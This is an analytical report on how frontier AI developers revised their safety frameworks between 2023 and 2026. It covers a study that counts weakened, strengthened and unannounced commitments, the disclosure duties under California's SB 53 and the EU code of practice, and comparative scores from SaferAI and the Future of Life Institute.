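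OpenAI published a twelve-item list of changes with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The list includes the competitor clause but omits the removal of a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to OpenAI's models. All that remains of that commitment is a clause on outside evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI.

Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The same revision removed the example of a doubling from its AI research threshold. Version 3.1 was the first revision published without a press release, but it listed six changes, and Zhu found this list more complete than the blog post for version 3.0.

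A changelog can also make a revision look worse than it is. Meta summarised its new rule for models in the High tier as "Deploy with mitigations", but the full text, which Zhu quotes, allows deployment only if Meta has validated that its mitigations reduce the risk to that of a moderate model or lower. The old rule set the same target, so the two rules are much closer than their headings suggest, although Zhu still classes the change as partly a weakening.

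### Files replaced under the same version label

Labs sometimes replace a file without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine such cases, eight of them harmless. For example, Anthropic added a link to one changelog and removed a line from a table of contents, and Microsoft repaired some broken text.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from February 2025, originally applied to models that match or exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models. By 28 March, Meta had replaced it with a file that had the same version number but omitted the words "match or", which narrowed the scope to models that exceed those capabilities.

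Suppose Meta's new model and a rival's best model both score 80 on an ability scale. The February file would have covered Meta's model, but the March file would not, because Meta would first have to overtake its rival. If Meta stayed slightly behind the leaders, its framework might not cover any of its new models, however dangerous they became. Meta could have argued that a model no better than existing ones adds little risk, but it published no explanation of the change.

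In the new file, Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model from helping towards "a catastrophic outcome" to helping towards "a threat scenario". This may limit the rule to dangers Meta has already described, though it is less clear that this change weakened anything.

Zhu detected these replacements by comparing successive copies, some from the Internet Archive. A reader who saw only the March file would have had no reason to suspect that an earlier version 1.1 was different. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosted them, so readers cannot check its account of the changes.

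### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The law does not define a material modification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

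The EU's code of practice requires more of its signatories. They must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, within five business days.

Neither set of rules prevents a developer from lowering a commitment, and both allow it to explain a revision in general terms. For example, when Anthropic revised the novel weapons threshold in its compliance framework in June 2026, it repeated the one-line reason from its RSP, which doesn't make clear whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would technically satisfy this requirement, though Zhu concedes that developers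 could use one to hide important edits among trivial ones.

Under SB 53, a company could also apply a weaker commitment for up to thirty days before publishing it. Anthropic promises to publish a new RSP no later than the day it takes effect, which is better but still doesn't guarantee outsiders a chance to object beforehand.

The legal duties under SB 53 probably do not apply directly to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's RSP, where the two companies make their more ambitious promises. OpenAI designates a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under the law, and Anthropic has its own compliance document. Google appears to use a single document for both compliance and its voluntary commitments, so a change to those commitments should trigger the legal duties too.

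So far, Anthropic has updated its legal document, the compliance framework, to follow its voluntary one, the RSP. It revised the RSP's threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026 and made a matching change to the compliance framework sixteen days later.

The duty to justify changes does not seem to have ended unexplained revisions either. xAI revised its framework on 30 June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Its criterion for deployment had been a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The revision replaced this with a general criterion that gives no number. Zhu found no published justification but may have missed one, so this does not establish that xAI broke the law.

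Microsoft's February 2026 revision shows how a legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a voluntary promise. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In its changelog, it describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that the discussions may become less frequent. The EU code sets twelve months as the maximum interval, so Microsoft could have kept the six-month interval and still complied.

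### Whether a commitment is harder to lower than to raise

An upward ratchet would need something to stop a commitment from slipping back once a lab had raised it. None of the known amendment procedures does this. Anthropic's board uses the same process in both directions, and SB 53 requires a justification for a stricter threshold as well as for a looser one. A few promises elsewhere in the frameworks do favour moving upwards:

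| Promise | Why it is weak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections "equally or more robust" | The board can remove the promise |
| Anthropic will "strive to avoid" lowering a Roadmap goal merely because it missed it | It promises only an effort |
| Anthropic will make "a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes in its safeguards from significantly raising risk | It judges its own attempt |
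| OpenAI will meet several conditions before lowering safeguards because of a careless rival | It can rewrite the conditions |

Anthropic has made the Roadmap slightly more demanding at least once. In April 2026, having launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects.

A lab could make its framework harder to weaken than to strengthen. Suppose a board receives five proposals to strengthen the framework and five to weaken it, all equally large, and approves 80% of each. Four changes pass in each direction and cancel out. Now suppose that weakening a commitment also requires the consent of an independent trust, which rejects half of the weakening proposals the board approves. Four strengthening changes still pass but only two weakening ones do, so the framework is stronger by two changes overall.

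Such a rule would make commitments drift upwards only if somebody proposed to strengthen them. Under Anthropic's current procedure, executives propose the changes. If they proposed only reductions, a trust with a veto could slow the decline but not reverse it. The rule would also have to apply to its own repeal. Otherwise the board could remove the requirement for the trust's consent in one revision and lower the commitment in the next.

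### Living documents and entrenched commitments

The best argument for easy revision is that labs have written bad rules. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had replaced the autonomy tests in its policy with ones it considered better. The policy was ambiguous and may have required a formal revision first. Anthropic's board also used to approve evaluations in advance, but this became impractical because the most accurate tests changed so often. If Anthropic had needed outside consent for each change, it might have kept using worse tests.

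Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the same dilemma for governments, which could entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Labs face a further difficulty, because a company that knows it can never withdraw a promise will probably promise less. Anthropic might not have offered to pause in 2023 if the offer had been irrevocable.

But a lab that can easily revise its framework may not do so when it should. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic committed in its early policies to updating them regularly. OpenAI still had not updated the Preparedness Framework when Astra reached the Critical threshold.

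The case for making a framework hard to change is that a commitment matters most when the lab would rather not keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observed that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, which makes trust the central principle. Rivals also have to rely on that trust. If a competitor expects Anthropic to drop a promise as soon as it becomes burdensome, the competitor has less reason to match it, and a race to the top becomes less likely.

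Labs could avoid much of this conflict by setting different rules for changing methods and core promises. Tests, testing intervals and technical definitions have become outdated fastest, so labs need to be able to change them quickly. A promise not to release or train a dangerous model depends less on current measurement methods, so a lab could require public notice and independent consent before weakening it. With a three-month notice period, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its pause commitment in February 2026, but it would have had to announce the plan in November 2025, giving rivals and legislators time to respond.

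## Counting which way commitments moved between versions

The revisions that critics write about may not be typical, because people rarely publish objections to a commitment that became stronger. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, avoided this problem by tracing each commitment from one version of a framework to the next. The study first came out in September 2026. In a recoded version released that November, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. That figure leaves out additions, and if every addition counts as an improvement, the share falls to 48%.

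### The documents and the coding rules

Zhu collected 43 files covering every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that METR lists. Five of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had issued only one version, so the count of changes covers the other seven.

The other seven developers revised their frameworks nineteen times, and Zhu traced twelve of those revisions for the main count. The seven revisions left out are Google DeepMind's first and six of Anthropic's smaller ones. In those six, Anthropic strengthened some commitments, such as its duties on Risk Reports, and weakened others, such as the range of insiders its security standard covers. Including these six might not have changed the total much, since the one Zhu traced separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, contained 61 commitments and only five material changes. The missing Google DeepMind revision could matter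 more, because the company has revised its framework only three times.

The unit of the count is a commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether it writes that it "must", "will" or only "may" follow it. For each revision, the coder looked for the counterpart of every old commitment in the new text, then searched the new text for commitments that had no predecessor. This produced 710 entries. Each has one of six outcomes:

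| Outcome | What happened to the commitment |
|---|---|
| Retained | Nothing material changed |
| Strengthened | It became more demanding in at least one respect |
| Weakened | It became less demanding in at least one respect |
| Removed | It has no counterpart in the new version |
| Relocated | It survives only in a companion document or as a non-binding recommendation |
| Added | It is new |

A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, who acts, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu judges how binding a commitment is by its wording, ranking "must", "will" and plain descriptions of current practice highest, then "aim to", then "may", and "recommend" lowest. In August 2025, for example, xAI changed a statement that it "would take steps" to stop an imminent disaster to say that it "may take steps", which is a weakening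 on this scale.

If a change strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, Zhu codes it as weakened, which makes weakenings look more common. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework extended the safety-case review from general release to all external deployments, but stopped specifying that a corporate governance body would carry it out. This counts as a weakening, although many readers would probably consider the new commitment stronger overall.

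The treatment of lost detail is also debatable. Under Zhu's rules, dropping an illustration introduced by "e.g." is not material if the underlying rule stays the same. Yet Google's removal of "e.g. 2x" from its research threshold is counted as a weakening. The change was probably material because other wording changed in the same revision, but the new threshold is not clearly harder to cross.

### The silent revision rate

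Zhu's main aim was to measure how many changes a developer leaves out of its own account of a revision. The coder classed a material change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its class but not what happened to it, and silent if the account mentioned neither.

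The study has two versions of the rate, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's revision from the beta to version 2 had 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate counts both the partly announced changes and those left out, which gives 24 ÷ 42, or 0.57. The lenient rate counts only those left out, which gives 10 ÷ 42, or 0.24.

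OpenAI announced in its list of changes that it would stop tracking persuasion, but the list does not mention a new footnote under which models distilled or fine-tuned from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safeguards. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so this exemption could cover many of the models OpenAI sells.

The strict rate is imprecise because it is based on only 42 changes. Its 95% interval, calculated with the method Zhu uses, runs from about 0.42 to 0.71. The interval gives a rough idea of how much the rate might vary if the same company revised its framework again in the same way. It does not describe sampling error in the usual sense, because the study covers every change in the revision.

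Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with some kind of account, and the other four, all xAI's, had none. Across the eight, the strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. A reader relying on these accounts would learn the direction of about a third of the changes, find only a general mention of another third, and find nothing about the rest.

These rates also depend on how finely a coder divides the text. If a developer loosens a three-step procedure and mentions the change once in general terms, a coder may count one partly announced change or three. In the September version, Zhu repeated the calculation with changes grouped by section, and the strict rate fell from 67% to 49%. The rate is therefore more useful for comparing revisions coded in the same way than as an absolute measure of openness.

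### Which way the changes went

The November version includes 306 material changes to existing commitments. Developers weakened, removed or relocated the commitment in 230 of them (75%) and strengthened it in the other 76. The breakdown by lab below uses the September coding, in which 229 of 299 changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, with 174 additions.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share | Commitments added |
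|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 31 | 29 | 94% | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 114 | 99 | 87% | 48 |
| Naver | 1 | 13 | 10 | 77% | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 68 | 48 | 71% | 22 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 37 | 23 | 62% | 20 |
| Meta | 1 | 23 | 11 | 48% | 57 |

Anthropic accounts for more than a third of the changes, partly because its framework is detailed. The share is still 70% without Anthropic, so the result does not depend on Anthropic alone. A developer that writes more commitments also has more to weaken. xAI promised relatively little in its first drafts, so its lower percentage does not mean that its framework is stronger than Anthropic's.

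OpenAI's 94% comes from a single revision in April 2025. The count does not include the rewrite described in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and one revision with mostly stronger commitments could change the figure considerably.

The direction can also vary a lot within a few months. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its RSP with version 3.0 in February 2026, it weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Less than two months later, Google moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, weakening or removing 6 commitments, strengthening 10 and adding 11. Google's previous revision, in September 2025, was more like Anthropic's, in that about three quarters of the changes were towards weaker commitments.

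### Testing the 75%

The study records 173 additions but leaves them out of the 75% figure. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a new commitment has no earlier version to compare it with. But the omission affects the result when a developer replaces one procedure with another. If a lab replaces a yearly safety review with a stricter one that has a different purpose, the coder may not treat the new review as the counterpart of the old one. The revision then contains a removal and an addition, and only the removal affects the headline figure. Anthropic's version 3.0 raises this problem, because the company dropped many of its old requirements and introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

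The 54 changes that went in both directions matter too. The table recalculates the share of weakenings under several different rules.

| Counting rule | Weakened, removed or relocated | All changes counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments only, as in the study | 230 | 306 | 75% |
| The same, without changes in both directions | 176 | 252 | 70% |
| Changes in both directions count as strengthening | 176 | 306 | 58% |
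| Additions count as strengthening | 230 | 479 | 48% |
| Both count as strengthening | 176 | 479 | 37% |

The last row favors the labs about as much as the data allow, because it counts every addition as a gain, even if the developer wrote only that it "may" do something. About a third of the additions came from Meta's framework, which it renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. Without Meta, the share in the fourth row would be about 55% on the September coding.

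The 75% measures what happened to commitments that labs had already made, so it is more relevant to whether commitments ratchet upwards. The 48% is closer to the overall balance of what the labs took out and put in. Neither figure includes the roughly 230 commitments that survived a revision without material change. If these are included, developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of their old commitments, strengthened 14% and left the other 43% materially unchanged. An existing commitment was therefore three times as likely to become weaker as stronger. However one counts the additions, the 230 commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated are difficult to reconcile with an upward ratchet in the texts.

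The larger problem is that every change counts equally. Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause training counts once, and so does Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework less often. A lab that gave up a pause commitment and tightened nine reporting deadlines would have a weakening share of 10%, although most people who worry about catastrophic risk would consider its framework much weaker. The count can also overstate weakening, if a lab loosens many minor procedures while strengthening the one that could stop a release. Zhu could have assigned weights, but they would have depended on someone's view of which commitments matter most.

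Reviewers who do make such judgements have reached a similar conclusion about the direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit's expert panel assesses AI companies, described the updated frameworks as "fuller" but with "weak teeth", which fits a record of many additions and many weakened commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. The panel included Meta even though Zhu initially coded slightly more of its changes as strengthening than weakening. The results can differ because the count weights all commitments equally, while the panel's finding concerns one important kind.

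An earlier assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and listed the changes for two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind. It is only partly independent evidence, because Zhu used several of its examples to calibrate the coding rules.

### Are weakenings less visible?

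On the strict reading, developers left 70% of weakenings at least partly unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so it could afford a pause in training. By version 2.0 of the RSP, it promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

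Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that people who write a changelog describe the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. These omissions should not favour either direction. The second is that organisations present a formal structure to outsiders that differs from how they work, and say less about changes that make them look worse. The difference between 70% and 52% fits the second explanation better, but it does not prove that anyone meant to hide anything, since staff may be more enthusiastic about a new procedure than about the one it replaces.

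The gap nearly vanishes on the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the lab omitted it altogether. By that measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent. Most of the difference therefore comes from changes that labs partly announced, which make up about 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. When labs did mention a change, they were more likely to leave its direction unclear if it weakened a commitment, as Google did when it described its capability levels as "sharpened". They may have preferred flattering language, or they may have been describing a mixed set of changes in general terms.

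### How reliable the coding is

One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, so an Anthropic product was used to assess Anthropic's own policy as well as those of its rivals. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. A separate check confirmed that the quoted passages matched the documents, which rules out invented quotations but not misinterpretations of the passages.

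For the November version, the same model coded all 710 entries three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu also had 249 disputed entries recoded blind and a smaller sample coded a second time. Models did all of this coding, and no human coded any of the material independently of Zhu, who had written the rules and already had a hypothesis about the result.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

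alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two coders disagreed on 10% of the entries and chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, alpha would be 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Researchers often want at least 0.8 before they rely on a result, and treat anything below about 0.67 as too uncertain.

The three repeat runs agreed closely on what had happened to each commitment, with an alpha of 0.90 to 0.91. They agreed less on whether the developer had announced the change. When coders had to choose between announced, partly announced and silent, agreement with the published codes was only 0.60 to 0.71. High agreement among the repeat runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

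Comparing the two versions of the study is a more practical test, because it shows how much the results changed when Zhu recoded the same documents.

| Result | September version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment | 77% | 75% |
| Strict silent revision rate | 67% | 64% |
| Lenient silent revision rate | 53% | 30% |
| OpenAI's lenient rate | 46% | 24% |

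The recoding barely altered the finding about direction, but it cut the lenient rate by almost half. It mostly reclassified silent changes as partly announced, and the strict rate counts both the same way. The finding about direction is therefore considerably more reliable than any claim about how many changes the developers did not announce at all.

There is no obvious sign that Claude favoured Anthropic, which had the second-highest share of weakenings in September. This is only mildly reassuring, because a neutral coder might have found even more weakenings. People or models from other companies could check this fairly easily by recoding a sample of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions.

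### Why the count does not show what rivals caused

The study compares each framework with its own previous version, so it shows which way a lab moved but not why. Developers might have weakened their commitments because they feared losing customers to less careful rivals, because they had promised too much in their first drafts before anyone had tried to carry them out, or because they were adjusting their texts to new laws. Any of these could produce a share of 75%.

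The count also doesn't measure whether frameworks are converging, because two labs that both weaken a commitment can end up closer together or further apart.

Some of the study's results offer weak evidence about competition. If competitive pressure grew as AI became more valuable, and that pressure drove the revisions, weakenings should have become more common. In the September version, the share barely changed, from 78% before 2026 to 76% after. Google's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, so by this measure Google did not follow the weakening in Anthropic's February rewrite. Five of the twelve developers had not issued a second version of their frameworks, although their rivals had revised theirs repeatedly.

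The silent changes also make a simple chain reaction less likely. A rival can match a weakened commitment only if it notices the change, which would often have required comparing the full texts. Competitors have more reason than most readers to make that comparison, however, and a lab may loosen its rules in response to a rival's product without reading the rival's framework. A count of textual changes cannot detect either kind of influence.

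The developers' own explanations are sometimes more informative. Microsoft used to repeat its in-depth assessments of a model's capabilities at least every six months. Since February 2026, it has promised to repeat them only if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it had adjusted the schedule "to align with emerging industry standards", which suggests it weakened the commitment partly to match other companies.

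## Scoring the frameworks against one another

To find out whether the labs' frameworks are becoming more alike, which Zhu's count does not measure, someone has to score the same set of labs against the same criteria at least twice, preferably with the same graders. A single round shows only how far apart the labs are at that moment.

Overall scores can still hide large differences. Suppose Lab A scores 90 for security and 10 for oversight, while Lab B scores 10 and 90. Both average 50, but their frameworks have little in common. If each copied the other's stronger half, both would average 90. It therefore helps to compare each lab's score with that of a hypothetical framework combining the best parts of all the labs' frameworks. If the frameworks were identical, the two scores would be the same.

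### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve companies in METR's catalogue on four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with security and other safeguards, and governance. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Published versions of the paper differ on some figures, and those below come from the latest, dated April 2026.

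A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores.

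Anthropic scores highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately aspirational, so the differences between companies are more informative than the absolute scores. The table shows the five companies that the paper treats as leading in model capabilities.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Security and safeguards | Governance |
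|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI (version 2) | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI (August 2025) | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Gap between highest and lowest of the five | 18 points | 10 points | 7 points | 36 points | 37 points |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
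| Best practice at any company | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The five labs' frameworks score within ten points of one another on how they identify and analyse dangers, the parts that commit the labs to the least. Their scores differ by more than 35 points on how the labs would protect against those dangers and who would oversee the decisions.

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using their usual weights. The result is 20 points above Anthropic's total, because other companies have strong provisions that Anthropic lacks. The difference from the median is largest for governance, at 20% against 75%. No single company is responsible for the high figure:

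| Governance practice | Highest score | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Executive responsible for AI risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies score 0% |
| Risk committee of senior managers | G42, 90% | Nine companies score 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine companies score 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Ten companies score 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies score 0% |

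Banks and nuclear operators have long had arrangements like these, and a lab could adopt them without a technical breakthrough or its rivals' cooperation. If competition led labs to match one another's best commitments, governance should be among the easiest areas in which to do so. The gap is therefore evidence against a general race to the top. It also complicates the idea that less demanding commitments spread while more demanding ones stall, because a risk committee is easy to set up. A committee could still be demanding in another sense, since it may prevent executives from releasing a model when they want to.

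Companies outside the leading five have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. For example, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scores 90% for promising annual external audits. The leading labs may be able to learn from these companies. But a company with less capable models also takes less risk when it makes a promise, because it is less likely to have to act on it.

### The same parts with different force

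These low scores are consistent with METR's catalogue, because SaferAI scores how fully and firmly a company has committed to each element, while METR records only whether the element is present. METR checked twelve companies for nine common elements and found them in 89 of 108 possible cases, or 82%.

| Element | Frameworks that have it, according to METR | Scores from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
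| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Governance scores range from 7% to 49% |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 of 12 | Anthropic 100%; seven companies 10% or less |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | 7 of 12 | OpenAI 90%; five companies 0% |

The labs have largely converged on what a framework should contain, but much less on what each part requires. One exception is explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, where the frameworks are both similar and fairly strong. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% on this, and six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, score exactly 75%.

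The frameworks are similarly weak on looking for unfamiliar risks. No company scores above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it has not already listed. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a dedicated workstream for identifying new ones. OpenAI has since promised less in this area, which made its framework more like its rivals'.

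METR's catalogue also shows how a comparison over time can mislead. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which used capability thresholds. By December 2025, it covered twelve, of which nine did. The three without thresholds, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, were not in the first edition, so the share could fall without any lab dropping its thresholds. A fair measure of convergence has to follow the same labs throughout.

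### What two revisions did to the scores

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, so the researchers could record how the changes affected the scores. Every change they list lowered at least one score.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In August, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. This change lowered its scores for outside verification and audits. Similar changes from "would" to "may" lowered its scores for escalating incidents and sharing information with outside bodies.

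Google DeepMind lost points for its less specific thresholds and for no longer naming its governance councils. It had promised that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models, but version 3.0 provides for an update only "if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues also marked it down for letting itself consider marginal risk in deployment decisions. They found no such provision in version 2.0, so Google added it in September 2025, five months after OpenAI adopted its competitor clause.

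These revisions hardly changed the totals. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier round of SaferAI's scoring, from July 2025, which also used 65 criteria. In that round, xAI scored 18% and Google DeepMind 20%, according to a TIME article reposted on the Longterm Wiki. In the April 2026 paper, xAI scored 16% and Google DeepMind again scored 20%. Anthropic's score fell from 35% to 34%, presumably for the same text, so rescoring alone could explain a difference of a point or two.

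The totals change little because each one combines 65 criteria. If all of them counted equally, falling from 50% to 25% on one would lower a lab's total by only 0.4 points, and it would take about five such falls to lose two points. A lab could also offset the loss by improving on other criteria. Google DeepMind may have done this by adding harmful manipulation as a risk area, since it is the only company that covers all four of the areas SaferAI suggests. An overall score is therefore a poor way to detect that a lab has withdrawn one important promise.

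### Whether the spread has narrowed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* comes closer to a repeated measurement. Its panel grades companies from A to F in six domains, including safety frameworks. The table compares the framework grades in the winter 2025 edition with those in the summer 2026 edition, which the institute still listed among its recent projects in early December.

| Lab | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | What happened to the framework in between |
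|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Rewritten as version 3.0, then amended |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | No revision |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Revised to version 3.1 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Replaced by the Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| xAI | D+ | D | No revision listed in the index |

On the index's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- is worth 2.7. The five labs' average rose only slightly, from 1.90 to 1.94, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.0 to 1.7 points, and the standard deviation rose from 0.49 to 0.57. The gap in overall scores, which cover all six domains, also grew, from 1.57 to 2.01.

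Most of this divergence comes from xAI falling behind. Without xAI, the gap in framework grades stays at 1.0, and the gap in overall scores shrinks to 1.34 because Meta moved closer to the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, went from the same framework grade to three different ones.

Even these changes in grade are uncertain. The summer index dates xAI's latest framework to August 2025, so the reviewers probably gave the same text two different grades. One new member had joined the panel. The Future of Life Institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a one-step change reflects general agreement or one stricter reviewer.

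The grades also moved in the opposite direction from Zhu's count. Anthropic's rose after a rewrite that weakened far more commitments than it strengthened, and Google DeepMind's fell after a revision that strengthened more than it weakened. Zhu codes the change, whereas the panel grades the resulting framework. Anthropic's reviewers, who had also seen its separate compliance framework, credited its detailed thresholds and its external reviews of Risk Reports, even though one of them thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers criticised Google DeepMind's lack of audits and unclear decision-making, both of which predated version 3.1.

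The index's overall grades can be compared over a longer period. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes an IEEE Spectrum article reporting that in the first edition Anthropic received a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got D+ or lower. By summer 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reached a C, while Anthropic had risen only to a C+, which suggests that the other two had moved closer to it. But the index covers much more than frameworks, and its indicators have changed. The 2026 edition alone added two, on safety incidents and military use.

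### How the choice of criteria affects the result

SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning, so others can check G42's scores, but it would have been better for an outsider to score that framework. The researchers chose the weights as well as assigning the scores, and one of them, Siméon Campos, is the lead author of the risk management model behind the criteria. The Future of Life Institute also takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and uses SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel does the grading. Agreement between the two assessments should therefore count for less than agreement between two independent ones.

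The order of the leading labs depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI only because of its governance score. On the other three dimensions alone, OpenAI would score 33% and Anthropic 29%, while Google DeepMind and Meta would tie at 23%. There is no obvious reason why governance should count for exactly a quarter of the total.

Using a different standard changes the scores even more. In an early comparison with the UK government's best practices, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Anthropic, then the only assessed company with a published responsible scaling policy, did particularly well in that category. AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's separate scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI ranks Meta narrowly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that other assessments also consider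 research and model cards, while theirs rewards explicit commitments in a framework.

That approach can reward detail over substance. The researchers acknowledge that a lab can score well for defining its thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model. A lab can also score well for promising an audit and then choose a weak auditor. Anthropic scored 100% for the timing of evaluations, as the only company to specify both a time interval and an increase in computing power. It has since dropped the computing trigger, which was a poor proxy for danger, and would presumably now score lower on this criterion.

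Still, the scores depend on more than length. xAI and Google DeepMind lost points when they replaced specific promises with discretionary ones, which outsiders would find harder to enforce. The scores probably measure how much a lab has committed to in terms that others can check, rather than whether those commitments would prevent a disaster.

### Whether the grades made labs improve

In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Building on that proposal, Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessment can improve the frameworks, because a company's reputation affects its recruitment and its relations with regulators. A short summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the index's aim as creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If this pressure works, grades could give companies the incentive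 needed for a race to the top.

Meta is the most promising example. It failed in 2024, came sixth in winter 2025 and rose to fourth in summer 2026, after publishing a much fuller framework that April. Reviewers praised its threat modelling. But Meta would have had reason to write more in 2026 even if nobody had graded it. California's law had taken effect in January, and the Future of Life Institute itself connects the leading companies' new frameworks with approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU.

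Google DeepMind added a governance section in April 2026, after a published score of 12% for governance. If the section was a response to that score, it was a partial one. The Institute's reviewers still could not tell which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits.

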